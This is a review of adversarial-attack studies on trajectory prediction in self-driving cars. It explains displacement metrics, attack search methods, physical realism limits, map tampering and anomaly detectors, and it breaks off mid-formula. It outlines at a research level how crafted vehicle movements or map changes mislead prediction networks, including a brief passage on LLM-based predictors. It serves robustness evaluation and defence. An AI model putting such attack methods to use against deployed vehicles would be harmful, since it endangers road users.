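# Robustness tests of trajectory prediction in self-driving cars, and what they say about safety under attack

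## How self-driving cars predict other road users and how attacks on prediction are scored

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because braking and steering take time, and a gap that is open now may have closed by the time the car reaches it. The prediction module, the part of the driving software that makes the forecasts, is usually a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic.

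Small, deliberate changes to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is also true of prediction modules. They slightly altered the recorded movement of a vehicle, fed the altered record to the module, and measured in metres how much worse the forecast became. Other groups have since run many tests of this kind. Whether the results indicate how a self-driving car would fare if someone near it drove in a misleading way depends on what the car does with the forecast.

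### From sensors to brakes

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional design as a series of separately built subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car of this design is travelling with another car alongside it in the next lane. The other car is driving straight and will continue to do so.

A self-driving car has to perceive other road users before it can predict their movements. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings several times a second, and a detection program turns the measurements into boxes, each with a position, size and heading. A tracking program links the boxes over time, which gives the car a short history of positions for every object. That history contains errors even when nobody is interfering. *Evaluating the Robustness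 of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) cites lidar manuals that list a distance accuracy of three to five centimetres. In the paper's own tests, random shifts of less than two centimetres in the lidar points changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%.

The prediction module uses the histories to forecast a path for each object. In this scene, it wrongly forecasts that the neighbouring car will move into the self-driving car's lane. The planner then chooses the self-driving car's own path and speed, using forecasts as its primary input, according to Wilson, Qi and colleagues in *Argoverse 2*, the paper behind a widely used traffic dataset. It finds that the two paths cross and plans to stop before the crossing point. Control software turns the plan into brake pressure. The car brakes hard for a lane change that never happens, and the driver behind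 has to react.

Zhang and colleagues constructed almost exactly this case from a recorded scene. Under planning logic like that of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, the false forecast led to a deceleration of 12 m/s², about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity and above the maximum that the software sets for normal driving. Many ordinary cars could not brake that hard, so the figure is probably best read as the deceleration the planner would command.

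Real systems are more complicated than the four-part sequence. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo's prediction module first sorts obstacles by whether they could affect the car's path, then picks one of ten models based on the type of obstacle and the situation. Published robustness tests, however, usually examine one network by itself.

Newer systems also separate prediction from planning less clearly. Guan and colleagues describe a shift towards "end-to-end" designs, in which engineers train perception, prediction and planning together to improve the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo outlines its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component fuses the sensor data. A second, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. Such a system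 keeps all the functions of the traditional chain, but its planning side receives learned internal representations of the scene as well as a list of forecast paths. This makes it harder to infer from a test of a stand-alone prediction network how much a wrong forecast would affect the system.

### The prediction task

At each time step, the module receives the last few observed positions of every tracked object, often with speed, heading and a map, and outputs a series of future positions. The lengths of the observed and predicted tracks differ between public datasets. The figures below for Apolloscape and NGSIM are the settings Zhang and colleagues used. Those for nuScenes and Argoverse 1 follow *Foresight in Motion* (2025), a paper on a newer prediction method, and those for the Waymo set come from its release paper, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger,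 Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | Positions per second | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 2 | 3 s | 3 s |
| NGSIM | 5 | 3 s | 5 s |
| nuScenes | 2 | 2 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 1 | 10 | 2 s | 3 s |
| Argoverse 2 | 10 | 5 s | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | 10 | about 1 s | 8 s |

These choices affect what an attack result means. Errors tend to grow with the length of the forecast, so an error in metres on nuScenes is not comparable with one on Apolloscape. A nuScenes history also consists of only four points, half a second apart, which leaves much of the car's motion between them unknown. This matters when judging whether a real car could have driven the altered history.

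The recordings may also be cleaner than the data a moving car has to work with. Ettinger and colleagues produced their tracks offline, with larger models that could use sensor data from after each moment as well as before it. They wanted researchers to be able to study behaviour without the noise of live perception.

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and its past positions are often not enough to tell which. Many prediction modules therefore output several possible paths, each weighted by how likely it is.

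### Scoring a forecast

Two distances dominate the literature. Let $p_i$ be the forecast position at future step $i$, $s_i$ the actual position, and $T$ the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) of a single forecast are

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert p_i-s_i\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert p_T-s_T\rVert .$$

If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m at four successive steps, its ADE is 1.25 m and its FDE is 2.0 m.

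When a module outputs $K$ alternatives, researchers commonly score only the best of them:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert p_i^{k}-s_i\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert p_T^{k}-s_T\rVert .$$

Suppose the forecast in the example is the false cut-in, with a weight of 90%, and the module also outputs a second path, with a weight of 10%, whose errors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 m. The minADE is then 0.25 m and the minFDE is 0.3 m. Both scores are very good, even though the module gave 90% of the weight to a lane change that did not happen. *Foresight in Motion* also reports brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the weight of the best path. Here $p$ is 0.1, so the brier-minFDE is 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11.

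Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only the most probable path, but this score can miss a less probable prediction that makes the car brake unnecessarily. A cautious planner might brake for a predicted cut-in with a weight of only 10%, even though both the best path and the most probable one could be accurate.

ADE and FDE also ignore direction. An error of 1.25 m along the road means that the module has slightly misjudged the other car's speed; the same error sideways may put that car on the lane marking. For this reason Zhang and colleagues added a directional error,

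$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(p_i-s_i)\cdot r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a vector of length one pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the other car's travel. In the worked example, $D$ to the left is 1.25 m if all the error is leftward and zero if all of it lies along the road. They took half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the average deviation beyond which an effect on the vehicle is likely. Their own braking case falls short of it: the average leftward error there was 1.27 m, up from 0.18 m before the alteration. So the threshold is a rule of thumb, and the planner's response has to be checked separately.

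A further common score is the miss rate, the share of forecasts whose end point is off by more than a set distance.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial trajectory is a vehicle movement designed to make the prediction module forecast wrongly. The attacker may want any large error or a specific one. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that only reduce accuracy from attacks that make a car going straight appear about to turn or change lane.

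Researchers limit how far the altered movement may depart from the recorded one, because an unlimited alteration would prove nothing. Zhang and colleagues kept every position within one metre of the original by default, which is roughly the space on each side of a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.7 m lane. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. In the simplest version of their test, they changed only the observed history and still scored predictions against the recorded future. This assumes that the attacker's car, after its small manoeuvres, carries on as the original driver did.

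Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if it assumes full knowledge of the system, and black-box if it assumes little or none beyond the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. In trajectory prediction, a white-box attacker knows the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its forecasts or, in the version that Li and colleagues study, only a yes or no on whether the forecast was wrong enough. Even black-box access is a lot to assume, because a stranger driving next to a robotaxi has no obvious way to send trial inputs to its prediction module.

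NIST's white-box category includes the "adaptive" attacker, who knows what defences are in place and works around them. Many white-box tests of prediction modules assume the attacker has complete knowledge of only one network, not the rest of the car.

One such defence is an anomaly detector, a program that flags observed movements that are unlike normal traffic. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) describes a common approach, in which the detector learns only from recordings of ordinary driving. Researchers do not agree on what should count as abnormal. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it by how the vehicle is driven and lists eleven kinds of bad behaviour, including skidding, aggressive overtaking and driving the wrong way. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*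 (2023) counts a movement as anomalous if it causes a large enough forecast error, for example an ADE above 5 m. These definitions can classify the same movement differently, because a car driving steadily the wrong way down a street may be easy to forecast, while a movement that looks harmless may be hard to forecast.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial trajectories it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal ones it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector that flags everything scores 100% on both. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple detector that flags a trajectory if its acceleration varies too much, and reported a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 27%. With that many false alarms, a car that braked or pulled over at every flag would be unusable, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how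 the car responds to a flag.

Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test runs on recorded data, so the system's outputs do not change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the system's outputs and the scene changes accordingly. If the car brakes, the following car must brake too or hit it. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop tests take few resources and are repeatable but cannot show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can show this, but it takes many resources and may differ from real roads. Displacement errors are open-loop metrics. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports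 that when researchers use them to grade planners, the scores do not reliably track closed-loop driving performance.

A larger ADE is thus a component-level effect, meaning an error in one module, whereas system-level effects such as a hard brake or a collision change how the whole vehicle drives.

### What has to happen before anyone is hurt

For an adversarial trajectory to cause harm in traffic, every one of these conditions has to hold:

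1. A real vehicle can drive the movement.
2. The self-driving car does not flag the movement, or flags it and carries on regardless.
3. The forecast goes wrong.
4. The planner reacts dangerously to the wrong forecast.
5. The reaction leads to harm.

Driving the movement is not simple, because the attacker's vehicle has to follow one specific computed path, a requirement that *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out in earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could steer the car, but their attacker must also guess beforehand how the surrounding traffic will move. A needless brake causes harm only if a driver behind is too close or too slow to respond. Early self-driving cars were often so cautious that other drivers ran into the back of them, according to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as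 a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026).

Tests on traffic datasets mainly measure whether the forecast is wrong. They limit speed and acceleration to help rule out movements a car could not drive. Some studies add a detector, but the tests often leave out the planner.

Such a test can overstate the danger. If the car would have flagged the movement and responded sensibly, the forecast error matters little in practice. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) raises this objection to earlier attacks, whose movements it considers easy to detect. The planner may also have no reason to react, because a forecast can be wrong by several metres about a car two lanes away, or about one that is pulling ahead, without changing the best path. The prediction module also makes a new forecast at every time step, so a single bad one is soon out of date, and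 a planner that waits for a cut-in to appear in several successive forecasts would ignore it. Waymo's onboard check might also stop some dangerous reactions, but Waymo describes it as a guard against collisions and violations of physical limits or traffic law, so it may not stop the car from braking too hard for a wrongly predicted lane change.

The same test can also understate the danger, because the simulated attacker usually searches for the movement that maximises ADE or a similar error, rather than one that causes a crash. An attacker who knew the real system could search for a movement that makes the planner brake, perhaps with a much smaller error, and could keep it within what the detector tolerates. Keeping the module secret gives only partial protection. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* notes that attacks computed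 on one model often work on others trained on similar data. It is unclear, though, how similar a company's private data is to the public datasets. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over 100 scenes drawn at random from each dataset, but an attacker on the road could wait for a worse moment than the average one, such as when a lorry is following the self-driving car closely.

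## Attacks computed on recorded traffic

Later studies have mostly kept the design that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, altering one vehicle's recorded past and measuring how much worse the forecast becomes. The studies differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect, and these choices change the results so much that a percentage means little unless both are stated.

### The 2022 benchmark

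Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors that were among the best openly available at the time. FQA uses only positions, and GRIP++ adds each vehicle's heading. Trajectron++ adds a model of vehicle motion and, where the dataset has one, a map. They tested the predictors on 100 random scenes from each of three datasets, Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes. They ran Trajectron++ on nuScenes both with and without the map, which brought the total to ten combinations of predictor and dataset.

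In the white-box version, a program started with a small random change to the positions and improved it over up to 100 rounds, each time following the direction in which the forecast error grew fastest. The movement had to stay within the limits described above, of 1 m and three standard deviations. Whenever a change broke a limit, the program scaled all of it down. If $H$ is the recorded history and $\Delta$ the change, the predictor received

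$$\tilde H = H+\lambda\Delta ,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest value that satisfies every limit.

Across the ten combinations, ADE rose by an average of 167% and FDE by 150%. Attacks aimed in a particular direction shifted the forecast by an average of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the road. In 62.2% of attacks, the shift was larger than half a lane (1.85 m). This figure seems to include errors along the road, which do not put the other car in a different lane, so it is probably best read as the share of large errors, not of false lane changes.

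The attacker needed less knowledge than the white-box setting assumes. On Apolloscape, a black-box search that used only the forecasts did about as well as the white-box attack. The team attributes this to the small search space of a few positions, each with two coordinates and narrow limits. The attacker also did not need to know how the surrounding traffic would move. When the team replaced the other vehicles' recorded movements with GRIP++'s forecasts in 75 scenes, the attack kept 95% of its effect. Attack movements computed on one predictor were less effective against another. About 90% of them still raised the error, but when the target was Trajectron++, the errors averaged only about 16% of those on the original predictor.

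Individual results also vary widely around the averages. On NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings, the ADE of GRIP++ rose 27%, from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, while that of Trajectron++ more than quadrupled, from 2.31 m to 9.64 m.

### How much the set-up matters

Zhang and colleagues varied their own test on Apolloscape, and the result changed by almost a factor of three.

| Test on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Shifts above 1.85 m |
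|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, path may move 1 m | 239% | 206% | 53.6% |
| All forecasts over three seconds, path may move 1 m | 142% | 127% | 22% |
| One forecast, path may move 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 27% |

The three-second test is closer to real driving, because a self-driving car updates its forecasts continually. At two positions per second, one movement has to distort six forecasts in a row, and a position that helps distort one may do little to distort the next. The average sideways shift fell to 0.95 m, about half the team's own threshold. With deviations limited to 0.2 m, the average forecast error still almost doubled, even though few people would notice a car that far from where it would otherwise have been.

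Accuracy on normal data was a poor guide to robustness. On unaltered Apolloscape scenes, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 1.31 m against 2.37 m for FQA. Under attack the order reversed, with 7.11 m for Trajectron++ and 5.64 m for FQA, and the same happened on NGSIM. The team attributes this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which means that changes to earlier ones have little effect, whereas Trajectron++ uses the whole history and the attacker can exploit all of it. This is a weak reason to prefer FQA, which also has high errors on curved paths. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ with a map still had a lower error than FQA under attack, at 6.81 m against 7.83 m. The map does not depend on how the attacker drives, so a predictor that uses it relies less on the altered positions.

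### What counts as a realistic movement

The limit of three standard deviations allowed very different driving on the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that it capped acceleration along the road at 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM, 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape. The Apolloscape limit is about the acceleration of gravity, which amounts to emergency braking. This may partly explain why errors rose more than average on Apolloscape, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Trajectron++ did very badly on NGSIM, which had the tightest limit.

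Another weakness of the limit on sideways acceleration is that it allows unrealistically tight turns at low speed. A car moving at speed $v$ round a bend of radius $r$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, and the limit on nuScenes was 0.94 m/s². At 1 m/s this allows a radius of about 1.1 m, which is tighter than any ordinary car can turn. The limit is strict at 10 m/s, where it rules out any bend with a radius below about 107 m.

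Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, replaced the dataset statistics with a simple model of a car. Their program changed the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius), which correspond roughly to the pedals and the steering wheel, and computed the positions from them. With speed $v$, heading $\varphi$ and a time step $\Delta t$, such a model has the form

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t .$$

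The program kept $a$ and $\kappa$ within the range of real vehicles. The nuScenes positions are half a second apart, so the program first reconstructed a denser path between them to apply the limits there too.

The team then re-ran the 2022 method on 150 nuScenes scenes. The table shows the ADE of AgentFormer, which predicts trajectories with a transformer, the neural-network design used in current language models.

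| Attack on AgentFormer with a map | ADE | Movements that break the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 0% |
| 2022 method | 2.34 m | 10% |
| 2022 method with real vehicle limits | 1.88 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, final observed state fixed | 2.23 m | 0% |
| AdvDO, starting state fixed | 3.39 m | 0% |

With real vehicle limits, the 2022 method had almost no effect, including on AgentFormer without a map and both versions of Trajectron++, where ADE rose by 3% or less. But AdvDO's own search found movements that a car could drive and that raised ADE by 85%, so these small increases are not evidence that the predictors were robust or that the earlier results depended on impossible driving. The 2022 method scales down the entire change when a single limit is broken, so tight limits leave little of the change. A weak attack result can therefore reflect a weak search, and the error a search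 finds is only a lower bound on the largest error possible within the limits.

It is unclear from this comparison how much of the 2022 result came from unrealistic movements. Cao and colleagues support their criticism by noting that the highest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², but Zhang and colleagues published a limit of 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes, so the objection about tight turns is stronger. AdvDO uses a penalty to discourage large departures from the recorded path, but Hagenus points out in a 2024 TU Delft master's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, that such a penalty sets no absolute limit. This may account for some of the gap between 1.88 m and 3.39 m.

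*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first looked for the positions within 1 m of the originals that most disturbed the predictor, without requiring that a car could drive through them. A simulated car then followed these positions as closely as it could, with a limit on how quickly its steering could change. ADE rose by an average of 120% and FDE by 82% across GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape.

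SA-Attack's movements were much gentler than those of the 2022 method, with peak acceleration below 1.8 m/s² in every scene. When the team re-ran the 2022 method, about 10% of movements exceeded 6 m/s², which they give as a typical maximum for an ordinary car. Zhang and colleagues' published limits would permit accelerations this high on Apolloscape but not on nuScenes, so the size of the contrast may depend on how the team set up the re-run. The more important finding, that a large forecast error does not require violent acceleration, comes from SA-Attack's own movements and does not depend on the re-run.

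### Where the altered car goes next

Most of these tests score the forecast against the recorded future, which assumes that the altered car continues as the original driver did. Suppose a basic forecast extends the speed and direction of a car's last two positions. With the nuScenes settings, positions are half a second apart and the forecast covers six seconds in twelve steps. If the car is driving straight and only its last observed position is moved 0.2 m to the left, it appears to be drifting left by 0.2 m per step. After twelve more steps, the forecast is 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 m off the recorded path, and the ADE is 1.5 m. This forecast uses no neural network and is a sensible reading of the car's apparent motion. It is wrong if the car returns to its old path, but if the car keeps drifting, the test has recorded an error that did not occur.

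In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues also tested a restricted attack that could change the car's past path but not its state at the last observed moment. AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) rose by 22%, compared with 85% when the attack could change that state too. They conclude that predictors depend heavily on the current state. That is probably true, but changing the final state also makes a different future more likely for the car itself, which may explain a substantial part of the difference.

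Yin and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the altered path join the first position of the recorded future. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues at TU Delft, 2025) alters the recorded future as well as the past. Its example is a car that is meant to turn left at a junction while appearing not to. An attack that changes only the past may leave the car where it can no longer make the turn. The predictor's forecast that the car will not turn left is then correct, so the attack has failed, even though a benchmark would count it as a success.

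In the Delft method, the whole movement, past and future, has to be one that a car could drive, and it has to stay near the recorded one. Hagenus allows the acceleration to differ from the recorded value by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, with an absolute curvature limit of 0.2 per metre, or a radius of 5 m. Curvature limits have the opposite weakness to limits on sideways acceleration. At 20 m/s, a bend with a radius of 20 m would require a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity, so in fast traffic the limit on distance has to do much of the work. Hagenus enforces it by adding a penalty to the quantity that the search minimises:

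$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\ln\left(D_{\max}-d_t\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the recorded movement at step $t$, $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed, and $n$ is the number of steps. The penalty grows without limit as $d_t$ approaches $D_{\max}$. In one version, $d_t$ is the distance to the car's recorded position at the same moment. In another, it is the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, which lets the car run early or late but not wander sideways. Hagenus argues that timing can vary a good deal without changing the manoeuvre.

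Altering the future also makes it possible to test for a more dangerous failure. In what Schumann and colleagues call a false negative collision attack, the other car takes a path that ends in a collision with the self-driving car, while the predictor still forecasts a path that misses it. The Delft attacks raised both the prediction error and the collision rate when tested on a state-of-the-art predictor. This rate counts overlaps with the self-driving car's recorded path, so the car has no chance to brake. The collision rate is still a better measure of danger than ADE, because it depends on where the forecast is wrong.

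### Fixing the error in advance

The studies so far set a limit on the movement and look for the largest error. DTP-Attack (Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sets an error that counts as success and looks for the smallest change to the recorded movement that reaches it. The program starts from a random movement that already misleads the predictor and moves it step by step towards the recorded one, keeping only the steps after which the predictor is still misled. The search has no physical limits, but the team counted a result as a success only if it also fit the vehicle model from SA-Attack.

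The team reports that average displacement error (ADE) rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, but these factors mostly reflect the target ADE the team set and the normal error. The search stops close to its target, which was 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. So without a map, the attacked ADE was a little over 8 m on nuScenes and between 4 and 5 m on Apolloscape. The factor of 4.2 is for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, where the normal ADE was only 1.00 m.

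The success rate is more informative. The team tried to make the predictor forecast that a car would turn, change lane, accelerate or brake. They counted an attempt as successful if it shifted the predicted path by an average of 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road. They succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against predictors without a map and in 41% against Trajectron++ with a map. The altered movements stayed within 0.45 m of the recorded ones by the team's measure of average distance. Each attempt used up to 1,000 trial runs of the predictor.

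### Changing the map

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues altered only the map that the predictor uses. They thought this would be more attractive to an attacker, who would not have to drive dangerously close to another car. They counted a change as "realistic" if it was hard to notice. For predictors that take the map as an image, the attack could alter each pixel slightly or flip up to 50 of the 10,000 pixels. For predictors that take it as a list of points, the attack could move each point by up to 1.0 in either coordinate.

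The team tested four predictors on nuScenes and scored the best of ten forecast paths. Errors rose by 29% to 110% on average, depending on the predictor and the score. Black-box attacks were much weaker, raising ADE by 16% for predictors that use map images and 24% for those that use points.

These percentages describe a different danger from the others, though they look comparable. The attacker has to break into the server from which the car downloads its maps, and someone with that access may have more direct ways to cause harm. The results are almost no help in judging the danger from misleading driving. They do show that maps make predictors more robust only when the map is correct.

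The main studies compare as follows.

| Study | Limits on the change | Main scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 m; three standard deviations of speed, acceleration and its rate of change | ADE, FDE, shift in four directions | ADE up 167%, FDE up 150% |
| Cao and colleagues | Vehicle limits; penalty for distance | ADE, FDE, miss rate, off-road rate, planning-weighted versions | ADE up 85% on AgentFormer with a map |
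| Zheng and colleagues | Small changes to the map | Best-of-ten ADE and FDE | Errors up 29–110% |
| Yin and colleagues | 1 m in the first search; steering limits; path rejoins the recording | ADE, FDE, miss rate, off-road rate | ADE up 120%, FDE up 82% |
| Schumann and colleagues | Vehicle and distance limits on past and future | Prediction error, collision rate | Both rise |
| Li and colleagues | Smallest change that reaches a set error | Success rate, ADE, FDE | 41–81% success |

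Neither the attacks nor the predictors can be fairly ranked by the last column, because the studies use different scenes, forecast lengths and limits, and a percentage rise also depends on how accurate the predictor was before the attack.

### Newer predictors

In 2026, Li and colleagues were still attacking GRIP++ and Trajectron++, which dates from 2020. Researchers have fewer results on newer designs, and those results do not suggest that the problem has gone away.

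*STEP* (2025) describes a platform for testing many predictors under the same conditions and reports the broadest comparison. The researchers attacked four newer predictors: ADAPT, FJMP, and the transformer-based Autobot and Wayformer. The attacks generally reduced performance. For all but ADAPT, performance fell less after training on Argoverse 2, which is large and varied, than after training on rounD, a smaller set of roundabout recordings. ADAPT was much less sensitive than the other three, so the predictor's design matters as well as the data. The size of the permitted displacement made only a minor difference, whereas in the Apolloscape results, cutting the limit from 1 m to 0.2 m reduced the rise in ADE by almost two thirds. If the *STEP* finding holds more widely, limiting attackers to very small deviations may offer less protection than the 2022 figures suggest.

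In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer, a simpler network and a third model trained by a different method. They trained all three on recordings of junctions and ran them on live data in an Audi test car, but the models did not steer the car. Without an attack, the models' errors were nearly identical, below 0.08 on both ADE and FDE. Under the stronger attack, FDE often rose by more than 5 m, and by nearly 8 m at worst. The transformer did slightly better than the simpler network in some settings but was still highly vulnerable.

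This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness, but weak evidence about hostile driving. The models forecast the test car's own path, not another road user's. The attack also directly altered the 97 numbers that describe the scene, each by up to 0.05 in its own unit. A change of that size is only 5 cm in another car's position, but in lane curvature it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attack could even alter the entries that record whether an object exists, and no driver could produce such a combination of changes by moving a car.

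Some researchers now use language models as predictors. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) tested this approach on highD, a set of motorway recordings. Small changes to selected input features raised the root mean square error, which weights large errors more heavily than ADE does, by 29%. The F1 score for predicting lane changes, which combines missed lane changes and false alarms, fell by 12%. A version that reasoned step by step before answering resisted the attack better. These results do not show that language models are more robust than other predictors, even though 29% is well below most of the figures above, because this attack altered input features rather than a path.

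### What the scores leave out

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, reviewed 17 papers on measuring or improving robustness, only some of which concern attacks. Most of the papers used ADE and FDE, which the survey argues are suited to normal conditions but of little use for judging the consequences of an attack. FDE, for instance, measures error only at the last point of the path. The survey also notes that papers on training predictors to resist attacks tend to evaluate the same few models.

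Displacement errors are still the main scores in the 2026 work by Li and colleagues and by Mohan and colleagues, with the Delft collision rate as one exception. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), many studies of prediction still focus on white-box attacks, although most driving systems would be black boxes to an attacker.

AdvDO gives some idea of how much the choice of score matters. It reports both plain ADE and a version that gives more weight to errors that would do more to change the self-driving car's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the plain score rose by 85% and the weighted one by 49%. The plain score rose more for all four predictor versions. Some of the added error therefore seems to be in forecasts that matter less to the car's plan, such as those for vehicles that are not in its way.

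An attack can also be dangerous when the average displacement error (ADE) is small. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the other car was moving into the self-driving car's lane, and the attack hid this. The ADE rose from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, well below their threshold of 1.85 m, but the forecasts showed the lane change 2.5 seconds later than they did without the attack. A ranking by ADE would place this case near the bottom, although it may be among the most dangerous in the study. Both Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues also connected their attacks to planners and reported hard braking and collisions.

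### The case for treating these tests as natural worst cases

The best defence of these benchmarks is that their attacks find rare but realistic situations in which the predictor fails, and that those situations matter even if nobody creates them on purpose. Zhang and colleagues concede that their altered movements change speed or acceleration unusually often, but they write that a small fraction of normal movements do the same and cannot be told apart from the altered ones.

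Several results support this. Their simple detector wrongly flagged 27% of normal movements, which suggests that uneven acceleration is fairly common. SA-Attack's movements were gentle, and people asked by Cao and colleagues to judge AdvDO's movements considered only about 4% of them to break traffic rules. The predictors were also less accurate in some ordinary driving. Normal ADE was 31% higher in scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², such as turns and stops at a stop line, than in calmer ones.

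But a movement can share a property with normal driving without occurring in it. Many drivers brake unevenly, but very few will happen to produce the exact sequence of positions that a search selected, out of everything within a metre of the original path, because it caused the largest prediction error. Nearby movements may be almost as harmful, in which case ordinary drivers could produce one quite often, or the harmful region may be so narrow that they almost never would. The benchmarks report the error at the worst point found but not how quickly it falls around that point, so they don't estimate how often such failures happen by chance. That frequency matters most for accidents, whereas a deliberate attacker needs only one movement that works.

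The main objection to these benchmarks is that a car's anomaly detector would flag the movements. This objection weakens as the movements become more like normal traffic, because they are then harder to detect without false alarms. The defence that they serve as natural worst cases also becomes stronger, since they tell us more about everyday driving. The jerky movements of the 2022 method and the smooth ones of SA-Attack may well differ in how closely they resemble normal traffic, so results for one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

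Limiting the alterations to perfectly ordinary movements would not fix two problems with the tests on recorded paths. First, the tests feed the altered positions straight into the predictor, whereas a real car has to measure them. Errors in detection and tracking might mask an alteration of only 0.2 m, or add to it. Second, the tests are open-loop. In the three-second test, the self-driving car continues along its recorded path through six misleading forecasts. A real car might have slowed down in response to the first, and the later forecasts would then have started from a different scene.

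## Detectors and other defences tested on the same recordings

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead*, published in 2024, argues that earlier attacks produce movements so unlike human driving that a car's anomaly detectors would easily identify them as hazardous. On this view, tests that use such movements cannot show how robust a prediction module is. In 2022, however, Zhang and colleagues had written that a car could not easily classify the movements in their attack as anomalous.

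The 2024 paper presents an attack whose movements are harder to flag, tested on two widely used predictors and two public datasets. The attack succeeded in more than 87% of cases and outperformed every earlier attack in the comparison. It also worked despite noise from the perception software, and movements computed for one predictor worked on others. The abstract reports a significant improvement in stealth but doesn't name a detector or give true or false positive rates. The case against the earlier benchmarks therefore depends largely on other researchers' results from running detectors on attack movements.

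Even a very good detector would not make the prediction module itself more robust. The benchmark figures could therefore measure the module fairly and still overestimate the danger on the road. The size of the overestimate depends on how many hostile movements the detector catches and how many ordinary ones it also flags.

### How the detectors work

The simple detector that Zhang and colleagues tried flags a movement if its acceleration is too uneven, meaning that the variance across time steps exceeds a threshold. A car that speeds up at a steady 1 m/s² has a variance of zero, while one that alternates between speeding up and slowing down at 1 m/s² has a variance of 1. On three-second Apolloscape tracks, the detector had a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 27%. Its accuracy was similar for attacks on all three predictors, so the uneven acceleration is probably not specific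 to attacks on one network.

Three seconds of Apolloscape data contain only six positions, which give just four values of acceleration. Acceleration is also very sensitive to measurement errors. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are successive positions, $\Delta t$ apart, then

$$a\approx\frac{s_3-2s_2+s_1}{\Delta t^2},$$

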